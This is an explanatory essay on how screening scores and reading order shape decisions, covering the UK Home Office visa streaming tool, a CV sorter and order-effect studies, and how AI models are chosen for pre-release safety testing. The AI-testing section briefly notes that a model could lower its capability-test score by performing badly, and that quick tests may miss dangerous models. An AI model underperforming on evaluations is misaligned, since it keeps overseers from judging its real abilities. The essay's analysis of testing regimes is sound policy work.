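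The Home Office could also have learned something about how the ratings affected refusals without an experiment. The third version of the tool turned points into colours, so some applications must have scored just on either side of the line between Amber and Red. Comparing the refusal rates of these two groups would be like comparing Wisconsin pupils on either side of the cut-off for a high-risk label.

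A mistake at Croydon created a small natural experiment on whether the colour rating itself affects refusals. Staff told Bolt that temporarily deleting one question had made the tool rate some applications Amber that it would normally have rated Green. The change had nothing to do with the applicants, so if officers refused more of these applications than of similar ones the week before, the colour was probably the reason. Bolt reports that the mistake created extra work but doesn't give the refusal rate.

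None of these comparisons would show which refusals were right. Less scrutiny might reduce refusals because officers wrongly refuse fewer honest applicants or because they miss more forged bank statements. To find out which, an experienced officer would have to reread the full file without knowing the colour rating or the first decision.

Bolt's inspectors reread 99 visit refusals at Croydon and Istanbul. They disputed 16, and the Home Office reversed six, upheld three and agreed to reassess seven. But the published results don't separate the refusals by colour rating, so they don't show whether mistakes were more common for Red applications. Checking Green grants this way would be harder, because officers had guidance not to keep copies of the supporting documents.

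Travel records can show whether visitors left on time, but only for people who received visas. If few of the applicants rated Red who received visas overstayed, the tool might have rated their risk too high, or the extra checks might have led officers to refuse those who would have overstayed.

### Nationality and the feedback loop

*Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (Monckton Chambers, 2020) summarises, from the claimants' side, the three main arguments made by JCWI's lawyers. They argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They also argued that the tool was irrational, because refusals helped to keep a nationality on a list of "suspect" ones, which led to more refusals. Finally, they said it encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

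The Home Office confirmed in a letter to Foxglove, quoted by UK Human Rights Blog, that nationality was "one of the relevant factors". How much it counted is less certain. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* alleges that people from countries on a secret list automatically received a Red rating. The Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which supports digital-rights litigation, says more cautiously that some nationalities "appeared" to go straight into the high-risk group. Bolt's reports establish that nationality affected the score, but not that it alone could determine the colour rating.

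The law let a minister authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could be listed for this scrutiny if it had a high number of "adverse events". These included overstaying and working without permission, but also having a visa application refused.

An invented example shows how counting refusals could keep a nationality on the list. Suppose two countries have equally strong applicants. With ordinary handling, each has 20 refusals and 2 breaches of visa conditions per 100 applications, or 22 adverse events. Any country with 30 or more goes on the list. After one bad year, the first country reaches 32, so it is listed and its applicants get Red ratings.

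| Refusals that a Red rating adds, per 100 | First country's adverse events the next year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37 | Stays on the list |
| 5 | 27 | Leaves the list |

If the rating adds 15 refusals, the first country stays on the list every year, although its applicants are no worse than the second country's. The count stays at 37, while the patrols in the urn model keep growing. If the rating adds only 5, the country drops off after a year. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how many refusals the rating itself caused, which can't be worked out from the published refusal rates, and on the real threshold for the list, which the claimants' published accounts don't give.

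Removing refusals from the count would break this loop, but the problem of selective labels would remain. When the UK refuses more people from a country, it has less evidence about how visitors from that country behave.

Refusals may also have affected ratings in other ways. Bolt found "Previous Refusals" among the standard building blocks in the Home Office's internal guidance on streaming, though he doesn't explain how staff used them. Officials judged the tool partly by whether decisions agreed with it. An internal review in 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of Red and 88% of Amber applications from India, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". That makes sense if the decisions were independent of the ratings, but if the colours influenced the decisions, agreement between them would make the tool look better than it was.

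A refusal could also affect a person's later applications. A delivery driver living in Israel applied to visit Britain for five days on a trip that his employer was giving to 700 staff and their families. The Home Office phoned the employer, who confirmed everything, but it still refused the visa, partly for lack of evidence about the driver's circumstances. It reversed the decision after Bolt's inspectors objected, but the driver had already missed the trip. His employer was no longer willing to pay for a visit, so the Home Office refused him again. Bolt warned that this second refusal might count against the driver in future. Bolt doesn't say what colour the application was rated, so the case isn't evidence that the rating caused the mistake.

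### The defence that officials decided every case

In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by the immigration-law information service EIN, the Home Office said the tool was used "to allocate applications, not to decide them" and complied fully with equality law. The distinction between allocating and deciding mattered legally because the ministerial authorisation covered closer examination of an application, not a stricter decision on it.

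There is good evidence that officers could disagree with the tool. They granted about half of the Red visit applications, and Bolt watched one officer grant two linked Red applications after checking the applicants' jobs, incomes and reasons for travel. Bolt was confident that officers did not automatically refuse Red applications. He was less sure that they considered each Green application on its merits, because they had daily targets, managers did limited checks, and officers granted nearly all Green applications.

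But a rating can change some decisions even when an official makes all of them. In the Utah bail trial, judges decided every case, yet seeing the risk score made them more lenient. That trial is only a partial guide to visas, because the score came with a recommendation. The visa tool also had other ways to affect the result, since it changed how much time officers had and when they needed approval.

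The evidence from the visa offices is weaker than evidence from a trial would be. Some staff told Bolt that the colour was right in most cases, but it would also have seemed right to them if it had influenced the decisions. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify those decisions. This suggests that managers treated the rating as evidence about the applicant, though it doesn't prove that the original officers did. By 2019, a number of decision-makers were complaining that they had to rely too much on the tool, and too little on their own abilities, to identify the risks in an application.

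According to UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove cited the 2017 inspection as saying that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt wrote only that there was a risk of this, and the Home Office strongly disputed even that. Bolt was mainly concerned that weak Green applications could be approved because they were trusted too much, while JCWI was more concerned that excessive suspicion of Red applications could keep honest visitors out.

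### What replaced the tool

On 3 August 2020, government lawyers told Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The suspension began on 7 August, and the Home Secretary promised that the redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. She also promised to assess how any new system would affect equality and data protection, and to disclose the results, according to Monckton Chambers.

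In the meantime, officials were to use "person-centric attributes" and ignore nationality. The Home Office aimed to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020, but the "interim workflow routing solution" it introduced that year was still in use for visit visas when inspectors examined it between December 2022 and January 2023. The department processed more than 1.29 million visit applications in the first nine months of 2022, according to EIN.

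The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of visit visa operations* found that the replacement "would appear to be compliant with equality laws". Ignoring nationality removes the loop JCWI described, but using a person's own record could create another. If a routing system gives more scrutiny to anyone with a past refusal, someone like the delivery driver could have their next application examined more closely because of the Home Office's original mistake.

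## Job applications and papers: reading the promising ones first

A Red rating gave visa officers more time for an application and required them to ask a manager before granting it. The makers of some newer tools want to change only the order in which cases are read. The same people would still read every case under the same rules, but they would start with the most promising ones. Any effect on the result would then come from the order.

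### A CV sorter for academic jobs

In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool of this kind, the CV Priority Sorter. Some of them work at AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies that offers the tool to hiring committees. A committee member pastes in the job advertisement and uploads the CVs, and the tool scores each CV mainly by its similarity to the advertisement. The member then labels some CVs as relevant or irrelevant. Once there are at least three of each, the tool trains a small model on the labels and re-sorts the CVs after every new label. It discards the model when the session ends and isn't trained on past hiring, so one committee's mistakes can't affect the next committee's ranking.

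The test pile was 300 invented CVs that a language model had written for a real assistant professor vacancy. Half of them were relevant.

| Reading order | Share of the pile read to find 95% of relevant CVs |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 95% |
| Tool, before any labels | 63% |
| Tool, after labels | 49% |
| Best possible | 47.5% |

If 10% of the CVs in a pile were relevant, the committee would need to read 16% of the pile, about 1.6 times the minimum.

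The tool did well partly because of an unintended pattern in the test CVs. The language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates, and every CV in the top quarter was longer than every CV in the other three. Sorting by length alone therefore put the 75 best candidates in the first 75 places. It worked less well further down, and finding 95% of the relevant CVs took 64% of the pile. The researchers then made a second set of CVs with similar lengths, and the tool still needed only 48% of the pile after 24 labels. But counting how often each CV named the publication venues in the advertisement sorted this second set almost perfectly.

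The tool also has a button that suggests which CV to label next. At first it suggested the CV the model was least sure about, which is a common way to train a model with few labels. In simulations with 120 labels, this made the committee read more than it would have without labelling anything:

| CVs the committee labels | Relevant CVs among the 120 | Share of the pile read to find 95% |
|---|---|---|
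| None | – | 65% |
| Chosen at random | 61 | 69% |
| The most uncertain | 22 | 82% |

Labelling a CV means reading it, and most of the uncertain ones were irrelevant. After reading 120 CVs, the committee had found 22 relevant ones and needed 121 more to reach 95% of all the relevant CVs. Even with a perfect ranking of the rest, it would have had to read 241 of the 300 CVs, or 80%. Labelling CVs at random reduced the total reading until about 80 had been labelled. The button now suggests CVs from across the range of scores, and Mohammadi and colleagues advise committees to label a couple of dozen and stop.

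An operator or a simulation entered labels that the researchers had fixed in advance. No committee took part, and the researchers state that this was not a user study. The audit shows that the tool can bring relevant CVs forward, but it does not show whether reading them first changes who is hired.

The tool may influence reviewers' labels as well as the order in which they read the CVs. It shows a score for each CV and prompts the reviewer to look again when their label differs strongly from the score. Since reviewers who agree with the score get no such prompt, second looks will mostly move labels towards the score, whether or not the score was right. The changed labels then help to sort the remaining CVs.

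### Tests of order alone

People can favour the top of a list without being biased. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), 1,079 people each chose four candidates from ranked lists of ten. The researchers told them that the ranking algorithm had analysed full résumés and considered how likely each candidate was to be hired and to complete the task. Anyone who believed this had good reason to start at the top. Measuring the causal effect of position therefore requires an order unrelated to quality.

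Rozencweig, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment*, used such an order to study how reviewers at academic conferences "bid" for the papers they would like to review. They asked 338 people online to bid on papers from a list of 550 and paid them more if they got papers that matched their assigned keywords. The analysis left out participants who ignored the keywords. In the three main groups, none of which saw specially sorted papers, the papers people chose were about 70 places higher on the list (13% of its length) than the ones they passed over. People chose both relevant and irrelevant papers more often when they appeared early. Most people slightly preferred early papers, while a few bid almost entirely on those at the very top.

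The same researchers ran a field experiment at a workshop with 42 reviewers and 93 papers. Fourteen reviewers saw an ordinary list, and the papers they chose were higher on it by 12% of the list's length, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The other 28 could also see which papers needed more bids. For them the difference was 3%, with a margin of error of 8 points, so there may have been no effect. The workshop listed papers in order of submission, and early submissions may differ from late ones in other ways.

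Bidders can stop once they have enough papers. Online, the researchers asked people who saw an ordinary list to bid on only 30 or 40 of the 550 papers, and counted any paper a participant never looked at as a "no". So the experiments show that papers listed early attract more bids, but not that a paper's position changes how people judge it once they have read it.

Code review is more like a committee that reads everything. Before a programmer's changes go into a shared project, colleagues check them for mistakes, and the usual software lists the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people to review a change made up of five short files. They hid unrelated bugs in two of the files and randomly chose, for each participant, which of the two came first and which came last.

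| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked special case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is statistically significant for the first bug but not for the second. But every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so the results can be combined. Of the 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the bugs, so reviewers' own statements that order doesn't affect them are poor evidence.

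The effect is much harder to see in real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next recorded change to it was a bug fix. The share of files with hidden bugs rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed 30th. On average, files with hidden bugs were less than half a place further down the list than the others.

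Even this small difference may not come from position. Only large sets of changes have a 30th file, and the bug rate varied far more with the size of the set than with position, from 35% for sets of ten files to over 60% for sets of two or three. Files in different parts of the alphabet may also serve different purposes. Rahman and colleagues say their result is an association and doesn't prove that order causes bugs.

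Reviewers also don't always follow the order on the screen. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found that code reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of 23,241 reviews, sometimes starting with the largest change or with the tests. The out-of-order reviews covered a larger share of the files, but choosing their own order may not have made reviewers more thorough, because a reviewer who comments on more files has more chances to break the alphabetical order.

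### Random order or the best first

To rank search engines, researchers have judges mark how relevant web pages are to a query. The researchers have argued for two decades about whether judges should see promising pages first. Some shuffle the pages to avoid bias, while others start with the pages that many search engines ranked highly, hoping that judges will work faster and agree more.

Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, compared the two approaches with 24 students, who judged pages for 160 queries without knowing that there were two kinds of order. Eight students judged each page, four in random order and four with the likely pages first, for a total of 259,000 judgements. These are the ranges across the four sets of judgements made in each order:

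| | Random order | Likely pages first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per page | 13–16 seconds | 14–15 seconds |
| Average time to find the first highly relevant page | 218–489 seconds | 130–190 seconds |

Judges agreed with each other about equally in both orders (0.43 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the overall mix of verdicts was similar. Putting the likely pages first helped judges find a good page sooner, but it didn't otherwise make them faster or more consistent.

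The order still affected which pages the judges approved. Sakai and colleagues used each set of judgements to rank 36 search systems, which gives 630 pairs to compare. On one standard measure, the rankings from two sets made in random order differed on which system was better in roughly 34 pairs, and the rankings from two sets made with the likely pages first differed in 26. When one set of each kind was compared, the rankings differed in about 50. Judges who saw the likely pages first tended to favour pages that many systems had ranked highly.

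The difference was significant on three of the four measures, but the significance tests treat all the comparisons as independent. The comparisons come from only eight sets of judgements, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. This is still the closest of these studies to the committee's situation, because the judges read everything and only the order changed. It suggests that order doesn't affect averages but does change the verdict on some individual cases.

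### Fatigue, caution and contrast

Reviewers read less well as they tire, and in a pile sorted by score they reach the lowest-scoring candidates last. If tired reviewers are harsher, as the university markers were, a low score helps cause the rejection it predicts. But tired reviewers may instead overlook faults, as the code reviewers did, which would help weak candidates near the end of the pile.

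When reviewers read the best candidates first, their caution at the start works against those candidates. Sakai and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Michael Eisenberg and Carol Barry in which people rated 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale. When the most relevant came first, people rated them too low, apparently because they were saving the top marks for something better. A similar experiment in 2004 found order effects with 15 to 60 documents but none with 5 or 75. The researchers suggested that 75 documents exhausted people, who then answered carelessly. Caution probably matters less when reviewers have only two or three ratings to choose from.

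Readers also compare each case with the previous ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* cites studies of sports competitions and the *Idol* television contests that found both contrast, where judges focus on how a performance differs from earlier ones, and assimilation, where they focus on what it has in common with them. In many such settings, later contestants rank better, the opposite of what happened to the university students. Contrast would nearly always count against average candidates in a pile sorted by score, because they follow a long run of better ones. If the order were arbitrary, an average candidate may follow a weak one and benefit from the comparison.

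Readers could correct for these effects by going back to early cases, but they rarely do. The students judging web pages could change any verdict, yet on average they changed only about four to eight of the roughly 200 for each query.

### When the committee stops early

Mohammadi and colleagues say that a committee using the CV sorter still reads every CV. If it reads all 300, it does the same amount of work whether it finds 95% of the relevant ones after 147 or after 285. The tool saves reading only if the committee stops early, but the committee can't tell when it has reached 95% because it doesn't know how many CVs are relevant.

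Suppose a committee has 100 applications, 20 of them from strong candidates, and needs to interview eight people. It recognises a strong candidate whenever it reads one's application, and it stops when it has found eight. If it reads in alphabetical order, and surnames are unrelated to strength, it will stop after about 38 applications.

| | Read | Not read |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidates | 8 | 12 |
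| Other candidates | 30 | 50 |

The committee made every decision itself and made no mistakes, but alphabetical order determined which eight of the 20 strong candidates got an interview. This order also puts the same people at the back each time they apply. If the committee used a new random order for each vacancy, every strong candidate would have a 40% chance of an interview.

If the committee records the 92 applicants it didn't invite as rejected, alphabetical order appears to predict invitations well. There are 8 × 92 = 736 pairs of one invited and one rejected applicant. All eight invited candidates come before the 62 unread ones, which puts 496 pairs in the right order. The first seven also come before half of the 30 weaker candidates on average, which adds 105. The AUC is therefore 601 / 736 ≈ 0.82. The surname score in the grants office reached only 0.60, with help from fresh readers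 and phone calls. Among the 38 applications that the committee read, the AUC is 0.44, slightly below 0.50 because the last application it reads is always a success.

A candidate's place in a ranked list can itself change the outcome, so anyone who judges a ranking by its results has to allow for position. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021), which proposes a way to check lists of job candidates for bias, includes an adjustment for this effect.

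A good score would let the committee stop even sooner, perhaps after ten applications. The eight people it invited would all be strong, but they would have been invited instead of the other 12 because of their scores. No committee that used the software would read the applications of strong candidates it underrates.

### Limiting the effect of order

Hiding the scores makes readers more independent, although the order of the pile still reveals much about them. But hiding them also makes the software's mistakes harder to notice, which is why Mohammadi and colleagues show the scores and the disagreements. A committee could get most of both benefits by having each reader record a verdict before seeing the score, and keeping that verdict even if the reader later changes it.

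The design in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) goes further in showing recruiters how uncertain the software's scores are. Its main table orders candidates by expected rank, which accounts for that uncertainty. A second table lists candidates whose rank is especially uncertain, and recruiters can choose how many of them to see. This helps recruiters notice candidates whom the software might underrate, but the simulations of the CV sorter suggest that it could add a lot of reading if most of those candidates are unsuitable.

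Shuffling within bands keeps the promising candidates near the front. If the committee divided 300 CVs by score into three bands of 100 and shuffled the order within each band, a tiny difference in score would no longer decide who comes first within a band. The committee could also measure the effect of position by comparing early and late CVs from the same band. A candidate just below the line between two bands would still come after everyone in the band above. If the committee stopped at the end of the first band, it wouldn't consider anyone below that line.

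Giving each reviewer a different random order deals with more of the problem. Nobody needs to know whether fatigue or contrast matters more, because a candidate would be late on every list only by chance. Separate orders also limit the harm from stopping early. If three reviewers each read 38 of 100 applications in the same order, 62 go unread, but with separate random orders only about 24 go unread. Reversing the list for one of two reviewers is less effective. In the bidding experiment, the chance of selection fell sharply just below the top, so candidates in the middle would have a poor place on both lists.

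Separate random orders give up the advantage of reading the best candidates first. That advantage is small if the committee will finish the pile, because the score then saves no reading. Reading order may also have little effect. According to The Tulane Hullabaloo, a student newspaper, alphabetical marking changes students' overall grade averages by at most 0.004 points. But order could matter more for a job, which can depend on one reading of one CV, than for a grade average, which combines many pieces of work.

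A score is more useful when the pile is too long to finish. The committee can check what it is missing by reading a few of the remaining applications at random. In the alphabetical example, ten random applications from the 62 unread ones would include about two strong candidates. The committee would then know that it had stopped because it had enough people to interview, even though good candidates remained.

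## How AI models are chosen for testing before release

Governments and companies that test AI models before release usually start with the models that could do the most damage, whereas a hiring committee using the CV sorter starts with the applicants it is most likely to want. A thorough test of a "frontier model", one of the most capable of its time, requires specialists and early access. Testers often choose which models to test thoroughly by a simpler measure, such as the computing power used in training or the result of a quick automated test.

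### The American order and its secret threshold

In the United States, the main rules are in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The Secretary of War acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. After consulting other officials, the NSA Director decides whether a model has reached the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

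Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These organisations may get the model well before the public does, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out compulsory licences and advance approval.

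The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify. The order also doesn't provide for full testing of any model below the threshold. If the benchmark underrated a model, the government might not find out, just as the city with the restaurant score doesn't find out about the cafés it never inspects.

The framework that officials completed in August seems narrower than the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers only closed-source models, which developers keep on their own computers, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The government can test an open model after its release, but the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release would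 be especially useful.

The people who need to apply the definition have found it vague. Sources told Axios that it was still unclear how to define a covered model, how to approach the government or who would review the models (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026). One source complained that the definition amounted to telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

Outsiders know even less about the framework, because the administration decided not to publish it and shares the details only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White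 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Publishing a cyber benchmark could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models on the questions, but keeping it secret prevents independent researchers from checking whether it picks out the most dangerous models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. This slightly overstates the Director's role. The Director takes part in both steps, but three departments develop the benchmark, and the Director must consult several officials before designating a model.

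The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model qualifies. But they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Federation also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

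Participation in the framework is formally voluntary, but officials have also intervened without using it. In June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the administration also blocked two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. In these cases, officials seem to have chosen individual models without a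 published threshold.

### Testing by agreement

The government also tests models through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, under agreements with the models' developers. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships.

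NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover testing after release, and NIST didn't say how many of these evaluations took place before release or how many different models they covered. The share of new models that the government tests therefore can't be calculated from this total.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. This lets testers find capabilities they might miss if a model refused every dangerous request. The announcement includes no rule for choosing which models to test. Since access depends on agreement with the companies, the selection presumably reflects what they offer as well as what worries the testers.

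The centre also has little capacity. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which models it has tested since May, or how thoroughly.

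Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others hope it will bring more influence and money.

A model selected for testing may not be tested thoroughly. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an AI agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. (An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.) Testers who don't look at every step can miss a serious mistake. Reading the whole record should therefore catch more of these mistakes, but it takes longer, so a centre with a fixed staff would have to test fewer models.

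### Washington first, then London

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, also relies on voluntary access. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is the closest thing to a public selection rule for either country's institute, and it favours models far more capable than earlier ones.

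A lack of access can override that rule. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but didn't get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had restricted the model to approved partners amid safety and security concerns. Such concerns can make it harder for a foreign tester to get a model, even though they make the model more worth testing.

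Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US testers had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises the report. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

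The request that Politico described was about who went first, though some headlines suggested that Britain would lose access altogether. If the official was right about the policy, it didn't stop the institute from testing GPT-6 Astra before release.

When an AI model's release date is fixed, going second can still mean doing a shorter test or waiting until the public is already using the model. Suppose a company allows 30 days for all government testing. If the US testers need 20 days, the British testers get 10, and if the US testers need all 30, the British testers get none unless the company delays the release. By contrast, an X-ray at the back of the reading list usually gets the same examination as one at the front, only later.

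The request may have lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, so American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the report. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to the report. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than for the original request, and it doesn't show whether the British institute has since received any model it had missed.

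### Computing power as a trigger

European and Californian law start from the amount of computation used in training, which developers can estimate before the model exists. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵.

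The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Two nearly identical models can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model is an exception. It must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluations if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

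California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the European threshold. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The state doesn't test the models or set a standard they must meet.

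The main advantage of choosing models by the amount of computation used to train them is that it can be measured without testing the model. A model can't lower that amount by performing badly, as it might lower its score on a capability test. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better data and training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, so a model below the testing threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it.

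European law offers a partial remedy by letting the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable power over individual models, though a state department has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

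### A quick test before the full one

Developers have more information than regulators, so they can use a model's actual performance to decide how much testing it needs. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since superseded, Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. It required a new assessment if the model was "notably more capable", meaning a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or had six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computation. Otherwise, Anthropic required no further testing.

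Whether a model reaches the fourfold limit depends on which earlier model it is compared with. If each new model has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third model after a full test would reach the limit when compared with the last fully tested model, because 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1, but no model would ever reach it if compared only with its predecessor. The six-month rule also covered models that had improved without much extra computation.

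Google DeepMind planned a similar schedule in its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024. It aimed to repeat its evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes two levels of testing. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that OpenAI can run on many models. A model that reaches a test's indicator level may have a dangerous capability. "Deep dives" gather stronger evidence through methods such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. An internal safety group reviews the automated results and can ask for a deep dive.

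A quick automated test works as a first step only if it rarely misses a dangerous model. Suppose 10 of 100 model versions have a dangerous ability, and the test flags eight of them along with 12 harmless versions. The developer then does 20 in-depth tests instead of 100, but it releases two dangerous versions after the quick test alone. It can't learn the miss rate from the in-depth tests because they cover only flagged versions. If it also ran in-depth tests on 20 of the 80 unflagged versions, chosen at random, it would have about a 44% chance of including at least one of the two dangerous ones. Random checks by customs officers serve the same purpose, but the checks take more work here because dangerous versions are rare and each in-depth test takes so long.

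Developers can sign Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code also lets signatories reduce their testing of a new model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on quick benchmarks relevant to that risk.

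These are the main differences between the arrangements:

| Arrangement | What leads to fuller testing | Who sees the measurement | Extra scrutiny | Full test for models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Government, and developers or researchers "as appropriate" | Government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No provision |
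| US centre and British institute | No published threshold | Developer and testers | Specialist tests, often with weaker safeguards at the US centre | Possible by agreement, including after release |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Developer and Commission | Developer's evaluations, with official tests possible | Yes, if the Commission designates the model |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for large companies | Developer | Published framework and risk summaries | No provision |
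| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic | Comprehensive assessment | Yes, once enough improvements accumulate |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Automated tests of dangerous abilities | OpenAI | Deep dive | At OpenAI's discretion |

None of these arrangements includes a full test of a random share of lightly checked models. Incidents after release may instead reveal problems with those models. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to the Straits Times. But incident reports miss dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used or noticed.

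### Expected danger and the chance of passing

All the published triggers for testing are based on how capable or dangerous a model might be. A score trained to predict a model's chance of passing a safety test could rank the same models very differently. For example, a model that is excellent at hacking but reliably refuses harmful requests would rank higher on danger than a much weaker model with poor safeguards, but it might also be more likely to pass.

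No government, testing institute or developer is publicly known to rank AI models by a probability of passing learned from past results. The NSA's process is classified, so outsiders can't rule out such a score there, but the executive order describes a threshold for cyber capability. The European code allows lighter testing for models that resemble one already assessed. This is probably the closest public arrangement, but it relies on a direct comparison with the assessed model.

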